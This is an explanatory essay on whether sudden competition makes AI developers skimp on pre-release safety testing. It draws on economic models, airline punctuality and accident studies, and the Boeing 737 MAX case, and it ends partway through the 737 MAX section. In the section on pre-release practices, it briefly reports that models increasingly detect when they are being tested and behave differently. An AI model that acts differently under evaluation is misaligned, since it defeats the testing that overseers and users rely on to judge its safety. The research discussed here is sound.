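# Do sudden competitive shocks erode safety investment at established AI developers?

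## The question and the economics it rests on

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour before release, but a company under pressure may not want to take the time. Suppose a developer is three weeks from launching a new model. Staff and a few outside testers are still testing it, and nobody can yet explain the results of two of the tests. A rival then launches a model that beats the unreleased one on most public benchmarks. Customers start to switch, the sales team asks for an earlier launch, and the developer has to decide whether to finish the testing before release.

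The rival's launch is a competitive shock, a sudden rise in rivalry. A new entrant or a credible threat of entry can also cause one. The developer in the example is the incumbent, a firm already established in the market when the shock arrives. It may cut its safety investment, which is the money, staff, computing power and time it spends on finding and reducing the harm its product may do. Economists have asked for decades whether competition has this effect on airlines and hospitals. The worry about AI is newer but already mainstream. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, counts this effect among the industry's market failures, since a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one.

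### What developers do before a release

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations measure usefulness, but the relevant ones here test for dangerous abilities and behaviour, such as whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Red-teaming is less scripted. People or programs try to make the model misbehave, adapting their attacks as they go, so that the developer can fix the faults before release. Bengio and colleagues point out that red teams with limited access or resources often miss faults, so a clean result proves less than it seems to. They also report that models now more often detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a developer probably has to do more work than before to reach the same confidence.

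The testing window is the calendar time between the testers' first access to a near-final model and its release. A release delay occurs when the developer holds back a finished or nearly finished model for safety reasons. The developer usually publishes a system card (sometimes called a "model card") with the model, which reports on its tests, risks and safeguards. Most large developers also have a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards or pauses. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most of these practices are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law. A safety floor is a minimum standard that someone outside the firm enforces, whatever the firm's rivals do.

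### Price, quality and what competition does to them

In economic theory, competition can raise or lower quality. When customers can switch to a rival, a firm loses them faster if its product is poor or expensive. This gives the firm a reason to improve quality, but also a reason to cut its price, which reduces what it gains from each customer that better quality might attract. Gaynor, Ho and Town (2014), in *The Industrial Organization of Health Care Markets*, find no general answer for firms that choose both price and quality. They show what the answer depends on, using a condition that Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner published in 1954, originally for advertising.

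Let a firm sell q units at price p, and let each unit cost c to produce. Its quality is z, and each unit of quality costs d, so it spends d·z on quality. Two numbers describe its customers. The price elasticity of demand, η_p, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The quality elasticity, η_z, is the percentage by which sales rise when quality rises by 1%. The firm's profit is

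(p − c)·q − d·z

Start with the price. The firm raises it until the extra revenue from the customers who stay just balances the profit lost on those who leave. At that point the margin, as a share of the price, is

(p − c)/p = 1/η_p

Then quality. Raising it by 1% costs 1% of d·z and brings in η_z per cent more sales, each of which earns p − c. The firm stops where cost and gain are equal, so that d·z = η_z·(p − c)·q. Dividing both sides by revenue, p·q, and putting 1/η_p in place of the margin gives the rule:

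d·z/(p·q) = η_z/η_p

Quality spending as a share of revenue equals the quality elasticity divided by the price elasticity.

In an invented example, the firm has an η_z of 0.2 and an η_p of 2, so it spends 10% of its revenue on quality. A rival then enters, and customers become twice as sensitive to price, which raises η_p to 4. If their sensitivity to quality doesn't change, the share spent on quality falls to 5%, because the margin has dropped from 50% of the price to 25% and a customer won through better quality is worth half as much. If the rival's entry also doubled η_z to 0.4, the share would stay at 10%, and if η_z rose to 0.6, the share would rise to 15%.

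The rule governs the share of revenue a firm spends on quality, not the amount. A firm whose revenue triples can spend more on quality every year while that share falls, which matters in an industry growing as fast as AI. Strictly speaking, the rule applies to a monopolist, but Gaynor and colleagues treat it as an approximation for a firm with rivals, which serves the customers those rivals don't take.

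When a regulator or a public payer sets the price, the firm's margin no longer shrinks when rivals appear. The firm still adds quality until cost and gain are equal, and the share of revenue it spends on quality is the margin times the quality elasticity, η_z. With a margin of 20%, that share is 4% at η_z = 0.2 and 8% if competition raises η_z to 0.4. Firms can compete only on quality, so more rivals mean more quality as long as the price exceeds the cost of serving one more customer. US airlines behaved in roughly this way under price regulation. As Rose recounts in *Fear of Flying*, economists argued that the suppression of price competition had led airlines to compete on service.

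AI developers set their own prices, so the version with two elasticities fits them better. It also assumes that customers come gradually, in response to small changes, unlike in a race where the prize depends on arriving first.

### Why safety is an awkward kind of quality

The rule assumes that buyers can see quality, which is only partly true. Buyers can observe visible quality, such as speed, price and benchmark scores, before they choose, but they cannot readily observe hidden quality, such as maintenance, clinical care and the depth of safety tests. For example, a customer who compares two chatbots in an afternoon cannot tell whether the safety testers had two weeks or ten.

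The elasticity of demand with respect to hidden quality is small, though not necessarily zero, because buyers learn about it only through noisy signals such as scandals and rumours. Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, explain that when buyers observe quality less accurately than price, their choices respond less to quality relative to price, and competition is more likely to lower quality. Suppose the price elasticity is 2, and the quality elasticity is 0.4 for visible quality and 0.05 for hidden quality. Under the rule, applied separately to each kind of quality, the firm spends 20% of revenue on visible quality and 2.5% on hidden quality. If a shock doubles the elasticities for price and visible quality but not for hidden quality, the firm still spends 20% on visible quality but halves the hidden share to 1.25%, a cut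 buyers would not see in the product.

Aviation fits the description. Safety is arguably the most important quality an airline offers, yet Savage observes in a chapter on airline safety that carriers rarely compete on it openly. Passengers learn about safety mainly from crashes. According to Moses and Savage (1990) in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, crashes are so rare and seem so random that they have little long-term effect on which airline people choose.

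Something similar happens inside the firm. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee with several duties and limited attention. If the employer rewards the duty that is easy to measure, the employee shifts attention to it from the others. Factory workers paid by the piece make more pieces of lower quality, and critics of paying teachers by test scores expect them to drill students instead of encouraging curiosity. In the model, a flat wage can even be best. If the duties can be separated, Holmstrom and Milgrom would give the measurable ones to one person and the rest to another. By that logic, a lab that praises its engineers for launch dates and benchmark scores should assign safety tests to different engineers.

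Unsafe products can also harm people who never bought them, as when an aircraft falls on a house. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim bears the harm, and none of it shows up in the developer's costs. Even perfectly informed customers would not fix this, because they are not the ones who suffer. Quality elasticity is therefore the wrong measure for harms like these, even when it is high.

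Thin profits also give a firm less to lose by cutting quality. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argue that when no court can enforce a promise of quality, a firm will keep it only if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year more than it needs to stay in business. At an interest rate of 10%, that stream is worth $100 million today. If skimping on quality would save $60 million once, before buyers found out and left, the firm keeps its promise. If new competitors cut the yearly surplus to $4 million, the stream is worth only $40 million, and the firm skimps. In a perfectly competitive market there is no surplus to lose, so the firm always cheats, even if every buyer learns of the cheating at once, as Klein and Leffler assume.

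Evidence on this point is mixed. Rose, in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with more accidents and incidents, particularly at the smaller carriers. But a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, as described by Brigham Young University, found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in their recent past. For every 10% by which results departed from the profit target, in either direction, the likelihood of an accident was 7% lower. If that is right, a firm just short of its target is more worrying than one in real trouble, which may be fairly safe.

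### Reputation, liability and regulation

Firms will not necessarily provide too little safety. Passengers may well overestimate the danger of flying and so pay for more safety than the true risk warrants, and in some of the models that Moses and Savage review, firms choose high safety to build a reputation. Klein and Leffler's argument also offers some reassurance, because an incumbent with a valuable brand and large future profits has a lot to lose by cutting safety, but a competitive shock threatens those profits.

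If victims can sue, harm to outsiders becomes a cost to the firm, and if the firm buys insurance, the insurer has a reason to monitor it. In practice, a firm's own care has only a weak effect on what it pays. Moses and Savage note that insurers usually based airline premiums on the whole industry's record, so a carrier saved little by being careful. The effect is weaker still for AI, because harm is difficult to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build applications on it, and their users.

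How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, e.g. travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice. The agencies pay for such accidents, so an agency that reduces them lowers its costs and takes business from the others. Competition therefore makes the agencies invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees do not capture the whole benefit. This is an argument against the idea that rivalry always erodes safety, but the main model covers competition between the provider's customers, not between AI labs. It also assumes that extra safety work never makes the AI less useful, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*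 (2025) similarly argues that fierce competition should produce considerable safety investment against many types of accident, but that frontier developers neglect research into possible catastrophes.

Regulation can set a minimum safety level, which removes the advantage of being less careful than rivals. In Tsoy's model, such a minimum raises safety investment, but a strict one cuts profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The minimum must also be enforced, so Moses and Savage separate two effects of airline deregulation on safety. One comes from the new economic incentives. The other, for which the government is responsible, arises if the government fails to provide enough inspectors and runways as the number of airlines and flights grows.

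### How to tell whether competition was the cause

Researchers first need a measure of how much competition a firm faces. They usually use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. One firm with 100% of sales gives 100² = 10,000, while five equal firms give 5 × 20² = 2,000. A high number means a concentrated market and, supposedly, weak competition.

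Comparisons of quality between concentrated and unconcentrated markets can easily mislead. Low costs may allow a firm both to offer better quality and to win a large market share, which makes concentration appear to cause the quality. Propper and colleagues explain that the places in Britain with many competing hospitals are often inner cities, where people are poorer and sicker. More of them die, so competition appears to raise death rates unless the study adjusts for differences between patients. Large hospitals may also produce quality more cheaply, so a study has to account for size.

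A better approach is to find a change in competition that the firms did not choose, then compare the firms it affected strongly with those it barely affected. This method is called difference-in-differences. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) sets out the simplest version, with two groups and two periods. Gaynor and colleagues describe how two teams used the method to study a 2006 English reform that let patients choose their hospital at prices fixed by the state. The reform mattered much more in areas with several hospitals close together than in areas with only one. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that the death rate among heart-attack patients falls from 10% to 8% in the areas with several hospitals and from 11% to 10% in the areas with one. The estimated effect of competition is the difference between the two drops, a reduction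 of one percentage point. A new drug that lowered death rates by the same amount in both kinds of area would not change this estimate.

This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the reform, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers normally check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. As *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) stresses, this check supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, since something else may have affected one of the groups at the same time as the reform. Applying the method to AI raises a more basic problem, because a famous launch affects every large developer at once and leaves almost no comparison group.

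A study must also choose whether to measure effort, outcomes or disclosure. Effort is what the firm puts in, such as tester hours or the length of the testing window. Outcomes are the harm that follows, and disclosure is what the firm tells others about either. The three can move in different directions. After the US deregulated its airlines in 1978, the accident rate kept falling while reports of less experienced pilots and postponed repairs multiplied. Moses and Savage do not find this especially puzzling, because newer jets needed less maintenance and the regulated airlines may have been spending more on safety than it was worth. Less effort therefore need not mean more danger. But severe accidents are so rare that care can decline for years before the accident rate reflects it. Similarly, an AI lab that automates its evaluations might learn just as much from a shorter testing window,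 or it might learn less and still have nothing go wrong for a long time.

Disclosure is the easiest of the three to observe, but also the easiest to misread. Each airline reported its own minor incidents, such as an aircraft hitting a baggage cart, under its own procedures, so a carrier that reported everything could look more dangerous than one that reported little. Similarly, a lab with a short system card may have tested thoroughly but not published the results, and a long card may describe many shallow tests.

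## Airlines: Southwest's entry and the accident record after deregulation

Few industries have as full a public record of quality as US airlines. They report the scheduled and actual gate times of their domestic flights to the government, which also releases a sample of their fares and logs their accidents. These records don't measure safety investment itself, but economists have used them to study how competition changed punctuality and accidents.

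A flight counts as late in the official statistics if it reaches the gate more than 15 minutes after its scheduled time. Passengers can look up how often a flight has been late, but they cannot see what the airline does to keep it on time. *Competition and Service Quality in the U.S. Airline Industry* (Mazzeo, 2003) gives examples of these measures. An airline can keep a spare aircraft in case one fails its pre-flight check, employ a large repair crew, or pay standby staff to replace colleagues who call in sick. If it cuts these measures, passengers will not notice until something goes wrong. Late flights are therefore a rough guide to how hidden quality changes under pressure, though they do far less harm than crashes.

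### How to recognise a threat of entry

An incumbent airline may react to a rival before the rival's first flight, as soon as it expects the rival to enter. Goolsbee and Syverson (2005), in *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, found a way to date that expectation by following Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier that was expanding quickly in the 1990s. Southwest often began serving an airport without connecting it to every other city in its network. In May 2004, for example, it began flying from Philadelphia. It already served Jacksonville, Florida, but did not yet fly between the two cities. US Airways and United, the incumbents on that route, could now expect Southwest to enter, and it did so in the last quarter of the year.

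In data from 1993 to 2002, Southwest almost never started a route when it served neither airport, and rarely did so when it served only one. When it served both, the chance that it would start the route in a given quarter was almost 17%, nearly 60 times as high as when it served one. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore date the threat from the quarter in which Southwest serves both airports but not yet the route. They studied seven major airlines on 838 threatened routes, about 500 of which Southwest had entered by the end of 2002. For carrier i on route r in quarter t, their model is roughly

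log fare = γ_ri + μ_t + β_threat + β_entry + ε

The constant γ_ri accounts for permanent features of that carrier on that route, such as the route's length. The constant μ_t accounts for whatever affects all routes in the same quarter, such as the price of fuel, and ε is what remains unexplained. The two β terms vary with the time before or after the threat and the entry. They measure how far fares have moved from their level two to three years before Southwest reached the second airport.

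According to Chicago Booth's *The Threat of Southwest Airlines*, incumbents' fares had fallen by almost 11% three to four quarters before Southwest served both airports on a route, and by almost 19% once it did. Incumbents could anticipate its arrival because Southwest usually announced a new airport four to six months ahead and had to negotiate for gates before that. In the final version of *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, more than half of Southwest's total effect on incumbents' fares came before it flew the route.

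Lower operating costs at an airport could have produced the same pattern, but fares on threatened routes also fell relative to the same incumbents' other routes from the same airports. Fares fell at Chicago Midway, which Southwest served, but not at nearby O'Hare. Goolsbee and Syverson think the most likely motive was to win loyal customers before Southwest arrived, partly because the cuts were deepest on expensive tickets and on routes with many business travellers.

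The method depends on incumbents seeing the same threats that economists see. Gayle and Wu (2013) found that they do not always do so. Incumbents raised their fares when the supposed entrant was an alliance partner.

### Late flights on threatened routes

*Do Incumbents Improve Service Quality in Response to Entry?* (Prince and Simon, 2015) found that incumbents' flights ran later after Southwest entered a route, and even when it only threatened to, although better service might have helped them keep passengers. Within the first year after entry, the share of flights at least 15 minutes late rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points, according to a summary in Dawn (2014). The share had been about 18%, according to Mother Jones' *Chart of the Day* (2013). Average travel time began to climb about four quarters before Southwest's first flight on the route, and three quarters after that flight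 it was two minutes longer.

The timing helps to rule out congestion from Southwest's own flights as the cause, because punctuality was already slipping before Southwest began service at the second airport. The effect of congestion also seems too small. In Mazzeo's estimates, each extra flight due to land in the same hour adds only about 0.03 minutes of delay.

Fuller aircraft are a more plausible cause of the delays. Goolsbee and Syverson found that lower fares attracted more passengers, and that the incumbents mostly put them in empty seats instead of adding flights. A full aircraft probably takes longer to board, so some of the delays may have resulted from lower fares rather than from a decision to spend less on punctuality.

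Prince and Simon offer two explanations. The incumbents may have cut costs to match Southwest's fares, and perhaps to discourage it from entering. Or they may have stopped competing on punctuality because they could not beat Southwest, which was one of the most punctual airlines as well as one of the cheapest, and looked for passengers who cared more about something else.

Incumbents' responses to other entrants can help show whether they were cutting costs or retreating from competition on punctuality. Cost-cutting should make them later when any low-cost rival enters, whereas retreat should do so when any punctual rival enters. Prince and Simon found that punctuality worsened only when the entrant was a low-cost carrier (Southwest, JetBlue or AirTran), which favours cost-cutting, though they call the evidence from other airlines inconclusive. An earlier version of *Do Incumbents Improve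 Service Quality in Response to Entry?* favoured retreat because incumbents barely reacted to Continental, whose punctuality was average. But Continental was not a low-cost carrier, so both explanations predict that incumbents would ignore it.

The timing also fits cost-cutting somewhat better, since delays grew in the same period that fares fell. Which explanation is right matters a lot for safety. Under the other explanation, an incumbent retreats only from the kind of quality at which its rival excels. An incumbent that is cutting costs may cut anything expensive that customers are slow to notice, including safety work.

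Prince and Simon later studied the reverse case, mergers that reduced competition among major airlines after 2000. Prince told Indiana Public Media's *IU Researchers* (2019) that punctuality did not get worse and may have improved slightly.

### Studies that found better service

Unlike some other researchers, Mazzeo found that flights were later on routes with less competition. The study covered more than 800,000 flights between 50 US airports in three months of 2000 and adjusted for weather, congestion, airport and airline. Where only one airline flew nonstop, flights arrived 1.35 minutes later than similar flights on other routes. That is a modest difference, given that the average flight was 10.7 minutes late and a thunderstorm added more than 12 minutes.

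The gap was wider on flights out of an airline's own hub, where it could move aircraft and crews between routes. Suppose American competed with Delta on the route from Dallas to Nashville but had no rival on the route to Indianapolis. If the Nashville aircraft failed its check in Dallas, American could use the Indianapolis aircraft instead. The Nashville passengers would leave on time and the Indianapolis passengers would be delayed, but American would have spent nothing extra on punctuality. A comparison between routes can therefore show a benefit from competition even if the airline's total effort stays the same. Mazzeo's data also came from a single year, so they could not show how delays changed when a rival entered a route. Some unmeasured feature of a route may affect both its delays and the number of airlines willing to fly it.

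Gil and Kim (2021), in *Does competition increase quality?*, followed routes over time and used airline mergers as competitive shocks. Suppose one airline serves Denver, another serves Tampa, and neither flies between the two. If they merge, the new airline serves both cities and becomes a likely entrant on that route, much as Southwest did when it began serving the second airport on a route. Other airlines already flying such routes cancelled fewer flights and had shorter departure delays after the merger was announced, and again when the merged airline entered. Their arrivals became more punctual only after the entry. The study covered seven major airlines in 7,762 markets from 1993 to 2013 (Smith School of Business, *The Quality Hit From Cartels and Monopolies*).

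Fares probably explain part of the disagreement. The incumbents Gil and Kim studied kept their prices unchanged, so winning passengers through better service was still profitable. Southwest drove fares down by almost a fifth before it had flown the route, and under the price-and-quality rule, a thinner margin weakens the incentive to spend on quality. Both results could therefore be right. A rival with costs similar to the incumbent's would push it to improve its service, while a rival with much lower costs would push it to save money.

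This cannot be the whole answer, because according to the Smith School of Business, incumbents also improved their service when low-cost carriers entered, which directly contradicts Prince and Simon. The findings may differ because Southwest chose its routes. If it preferred places where traffic was already growing, delays there might have increased even if it had not entered. Airlines consider their whole networks when they merge, so the timing of a merger depends less on conditions on any one route.

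The choice of baseline may matter too. If punctuality starts to slip a year before entry, a study that uses the last few quarters before entry as its baseline starts from an unusually bad level and may find an improvement. Lateness alone is also an incomplete measure of reliability, since an airline that cancels fewer doubtful flights will probably run more of them late, although the incumbents in Gil and Kim's study improved on both lateness and cancellations.

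A more recent case weakens the idea that low-fare rivals always make incumbents less reliable. Khanna's *Low Fares Done Right?* studied nearly 500 routes that Frontier Airlines entered after it became an ultra-low-cost carrier in 2014. Incumbents cut their average fares by 7.2%, or about $14 a ticket, a smaller cut than Southwest provoked, and their reliability hardly changed. They also flew 10.1% more flights to carry 13.1% more passengers, so their aircraft did not become much fuller. That would explain why reliability held steady if crowded aircraft caused some of the delays on Southwest's routes.

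Competition may have a different effect on amenities that passengers can compare before they book. Kim, Liu and Rupp (2016), in *When Do Firms Offer Higher Product Quality?*, found that airlines offered more Wi-Fi, entertainment and power outlets on more competitive routes. An airline might well add power outlets and cut standby crews in the same year.

The evidence on how incumbents respond is unsettled, even for Southwest. Goolsbee and Syverson found only weak signs that threatened incumbents added capacity, while Ethiraj and Zhou (2019) found that between 2003 and 2012 full-service incumbents did add capacity and low-cost ones did not respond. *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* notes that later studies conflict on when incumbents respond, how strongly and by what means.

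### The accident record after 1978

Deregulation was a much larger shock than Southwest's arrival on a route. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly where. The US phased these controls out by 1983. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) reports that the number of large jet airlines grew from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety.

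Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, fitted a trend to accidents per departure from 1955 to 1977 and extended it to 1990. Actual rates after deregulation stayed close to this trend, although they were slightly above it in the last four years. The accident rate was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before.

The incumbents did even better than the industry as a whole. Rose cites calculations by Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins that a passenger's risk of death on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. On the established airlines it fell to 1 in 11.8 million. On airlines that had entered since deregulation it was 1 in 870,000, but that figure rests on three fatal accidents. Studies that count all accidents mostly find the new airlines no worse than the established ones.

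The record looks less reassuring with data up to 1996. Savage projected the 1960–78 trend forward and found that accidents per departure had levelled off and were well above the projection. Deaths per passenger mile kept falling as before, at least until a run of unusually deadly crashes in 1994–96. Part of that fall came from longer flights, which add miles but no extra take-offs or landings, where most of the danger lies.

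Savage also repeated Rose's statistical test on the longer data and, like Rose, found no significant break in 1978. Extending the trend from 1960 to 1978 sets a different standard, because it assumes that the progress of those years would have continued. Jets and better air traffic control arrived in that period, and the accident rate fell by 8.2% a year in the 1970s. Savage doubts that deregulation ended this progress. The Boeing 727 and the DC-9 were still the backbone of the domestic fleet in 1996, and Savage thinks their success would probably have kept them in service under regulation too.

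### Profits, maintenance and risk

An industry average can hide trouble at individual airlines, so the studies of profits are a useful check. Rose's study of 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 treats accidents as random events whose expected number depends on the airline's circumstances:

expected accidents = departures × exp(β·X)

X stands for conditions such as the airline's profit margin in the previous year, the average length of its flights and its experience, and β stands for the weight of each. The exponential form keeps the accident rate above zero and makes it change by about the same percentage with each extra percentage point of margin. Rose estimated that a margin 7.6 points higher, a typical difference in the sample, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, the rate would fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

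That estimate is imprecise, and it might reflect good managers producing both profits and safety. To check this, Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years, which removes any lasting difference in management. The link between profits and safety became stronger and more precise, although there was still no clear link among the largest airlines. Among small airlines in 1981–86, one extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents (hazards that did not end in an accident).

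Savage objects that about three-quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation. In the 1960s and 1970s, richer airlines may have bought the safer new jets sooner, in which case the result would be weak evidence about competition. This objection doesn't apply to the incident figures, but they depend on honest reporting. If struggling airlines reported a smaller share of their incidents, the true link would be stronger than the one Rose found.

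Even if Rose is right, the effect could easily be too small to see in a chart of the industry's total accidents. In Rose's later review, a drop of five points in the profit margin means about 5% more accidents. If deregulation had cut every airline's margin by that much, accidents would have fallen by 54% instead of about 56%. The same drop goes with at least 15% more fatal accidents. That increase is more serious but harder to estimate, because there are so few fatal accidents.

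Madsen's finding that accidents are likeliest when profits are close to target may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Most of them looked for a linear relationship between profits and accidents. If risk peaks near the target, a sample of airlines that mostly earn more than their target will show accidents falling as profits rise, as in Rose's study, and a sample of airlines that mostly earn less will show the opposite. BYU reports that the pattern held for both 915 accidents and 5,829 lesser incidents. Madsen argues that people take risks to reach a goal without realising it, and doesn't think managers consciously trade safety for profit. If he is right, a new rival would be most dangerous to safety when it reduces an incumbent's profits from well above target to near it, though this is an extrapolation because Madsen did not study the arrival of rivals.

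Maintenance records provide the closest thing to a direct measure of safety effort. Mark Kennet, whose study Rose summarises, traced the histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the engines went longer between repair shop visits but were no more likely to shut down. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71% between the 1970s and the early 1980s, more than accidents overall. The airlines may have found more efficient ways to maintain their engines, although 42 engines is a small sample.

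Pilots were less confident. In a 1986 survey by their union, which Savage warns is not an unbiased source, about half said their aircraft had too many components with postponed maintenance. Ten percent said they were often pressed to break the rules by flying with equipment out of order, and another 40% said this happened sometimes. Pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to say deregulation had harmed safety.

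### Why accidents did not follow punctuality

Incumbents could become less punctual without having more accidents. Some of this contrast may arise because accidents are much rarer than late flights, which makes changes in accident risk harder to detect. About one flight in five is late, so a change shows up within months. In the early 1980s, there were about three accidents per million departures. At that rate, a hypothetical industry with five million departures a year would expect 15 accidents. If the risk rose by 18%, the same proportion as late flights after Southwest's entry, it would expect about 18. The count typically varies by about four a year through chance alone, so the increase would take years to detect. The two kinds of evidence also come from different shocks in different decades, and none of these studies measured punctuality and accidents on the same routes.

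Federal oversight is the obvious possible explanation for why accidents did not rise, because the law sets minimum standards for pilots, maintenance and equipment but does not require flights to arrive on time. Inspection weakened as competition grew. Savage reports that the number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, and the agency admitted that it had left most routine inspections undone while it certified new airlines. Accidents still did not rise, so frequent inspection can't have kept them down, at least over those few years. The standards may still have mattered, since an airline cannot easily hide that its pilots lack a licence.

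Small commuter airlines provide some evidence that oversight can protect safety. In 1978 the FAA tightened the rules for these airlines on pilots, training, maintenance and equipment. Rose reports that their passengers' death rate then fell by more than half, mostly because of a drop in accidents from the causes that the rules addressed. Savage attributes more of the improvement to better aircraft, as turboprops grew from 23% of the commuter fleet in 1978 to 72% in 1994. The FAA may also have watched the largest airlines more closely, which might explain why profits made no clear difference to accidents there.

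Publicity is a weaker explanation than it first appears. In the year to September 1989, the New York Times ran 51 front-page stories about the dangers of commercial jets and seven about cancer. But the studies in Rose's review found that customers and investors punished airlines only lightly for crashes. An airline's shares typically fell about 1.3% on the first trading day after a fatal crash. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, one in three travellers who would otherwise have booked a DC-10 avoided it for two weeks, but bookings had nearly recovered within eight weeks.

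The manufacturer's shares did fall steeply after an earlier DC-10 crash in 1979, losing about 10% in the first days and another 10% when the FAA grounded the whole fleet. Investors may therefore have worried more about the regulator than about losing passengers. Rose adds that a mild reaction does not prove that reputation is useless. Travellers expect an occasional crash even from a careful airline, but might still avoid one they came to see as careless. Publicity may also promote safety by sustaining political demand for strict rules.

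Better technology explains the long decline in accidents well, and the end of rapid progress explains why the rate levelled off after 1980. Technology is less able to explain why the rate did not rise, since accidents should eventually have increased if aircraft had stopped improving and airlines had seriously cut back on care. Savage suggests that safety may depend partly on past spending. An airline short of money may still have the well-trained crews, new aircraft and spare parts it paid for in better years, and these would protect passengers for some time after the spending stopped. Savage thinks the country was lucky to avoid a major crash in the early 1980s at an airline on the verge of closing.

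Of these explanations, legal minimum standards best fit the difference between punctuality and accidents, although the evidence is circumstantial. They would have limited how far an airline could cut, while good aircraft and past investment reduced the effect of the cuts it did make.

Savage also roughly estimated that deregulation caused 9 to 12 deaths a year, only about 2.5 of them due to airlines under financial pressure. Most of the others occurred because commuter aircraft replaced jets on some routes, and about one a year because new airlines had worse accident records. Savage weighs these deaths against 200 to 300 road deaths avoided each year, because more flights and lower fares led people to fly instead of drive.

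## Boeing's answer to the Airbus A320neo

The airline studies cover thousands of flights but cannot show what managers and engineers said to one another when a rival appeared. Much of that record is public for Boeing. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The committee's Democratic staff reported the findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing's situation is closer than the airlines' to that of an AI developer facing a rival's launch, because Boeing was an established developer of a complex product and changed its plans when a competitor moved first.

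### Eight months from one plan to another

On 1 December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling A320 with new engines. Airbus (2010) promised fuel savings of up to 15% and deliveries from spring 2016. Hepher (2010) reported in *Airbus in $1.3 billion revamp to boost A320 sales* that the project would cost just over €1 billion and that Airbus was itself trying to fend off new competitors.

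Boeing's 737 was the A320's main competitor. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees that it was hard to make a business case for giving the 737 new engines, the approach Airbus had taken with the A320neo. He expected Boeing to design a new small aircraft instead, for release towards the end of the decade.

In the spring of 2011, the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, according to a New York Times report cited by the House committee. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. On 20 July, Airbus announced that American had ordered 260 of its aircraft, including 130 A320neos. American also promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s, although Boeing had not yet formally approved the project. Boeing launched it on 30 August,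 with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft. One industry analyst estimated that re-engining the 737 would cost about $3 billion and a new design about $10 billion. A new design would also have taken longer, and the A320neo was already on sale.

### What MCAS was for

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low on the ground. The new engines were too big to hang where the old ones had, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was high, this tended to make the nose rise further, which could lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor measured a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Each aircraft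 had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor was faulty, MCAS could push the nose down during a normal climb, and do it again after the pilots had corrected it.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had activated more than 20 times before the crash. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after four MCAS activations, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

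### The schedule and the training target

Senior managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, set to milestones such as the first flight. The programme's general manager called it an "excitement generator" but told the House committee that it also reminded staff of the schedule. After the first flight, Boeing gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, stock options to thank him for keeping to that schedule. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn about this kind of reward, since a date is much easier to measure than the quality of a safety analysis.

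In 2012 Boeing also saved money by cutting 2,000 hours of regression testing, which checks that changes have not broken parts of the aircraft's electronics that used to work. It considered cutting another 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. Such cuts reduce safety effort, though it is unclear whether the lost hours would have exposed the fault in MCAS.

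The training target probably mattered more. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, which would make the new aircraft cheaper for airlines that already flew 737s. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest that cut the price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. By early 2017 Southwest had ordered 200 and held options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing $391 million. Teal told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In a 2013 email to senior managers, he listed a change that MCAS made to the autopilot among the threats to that objective.

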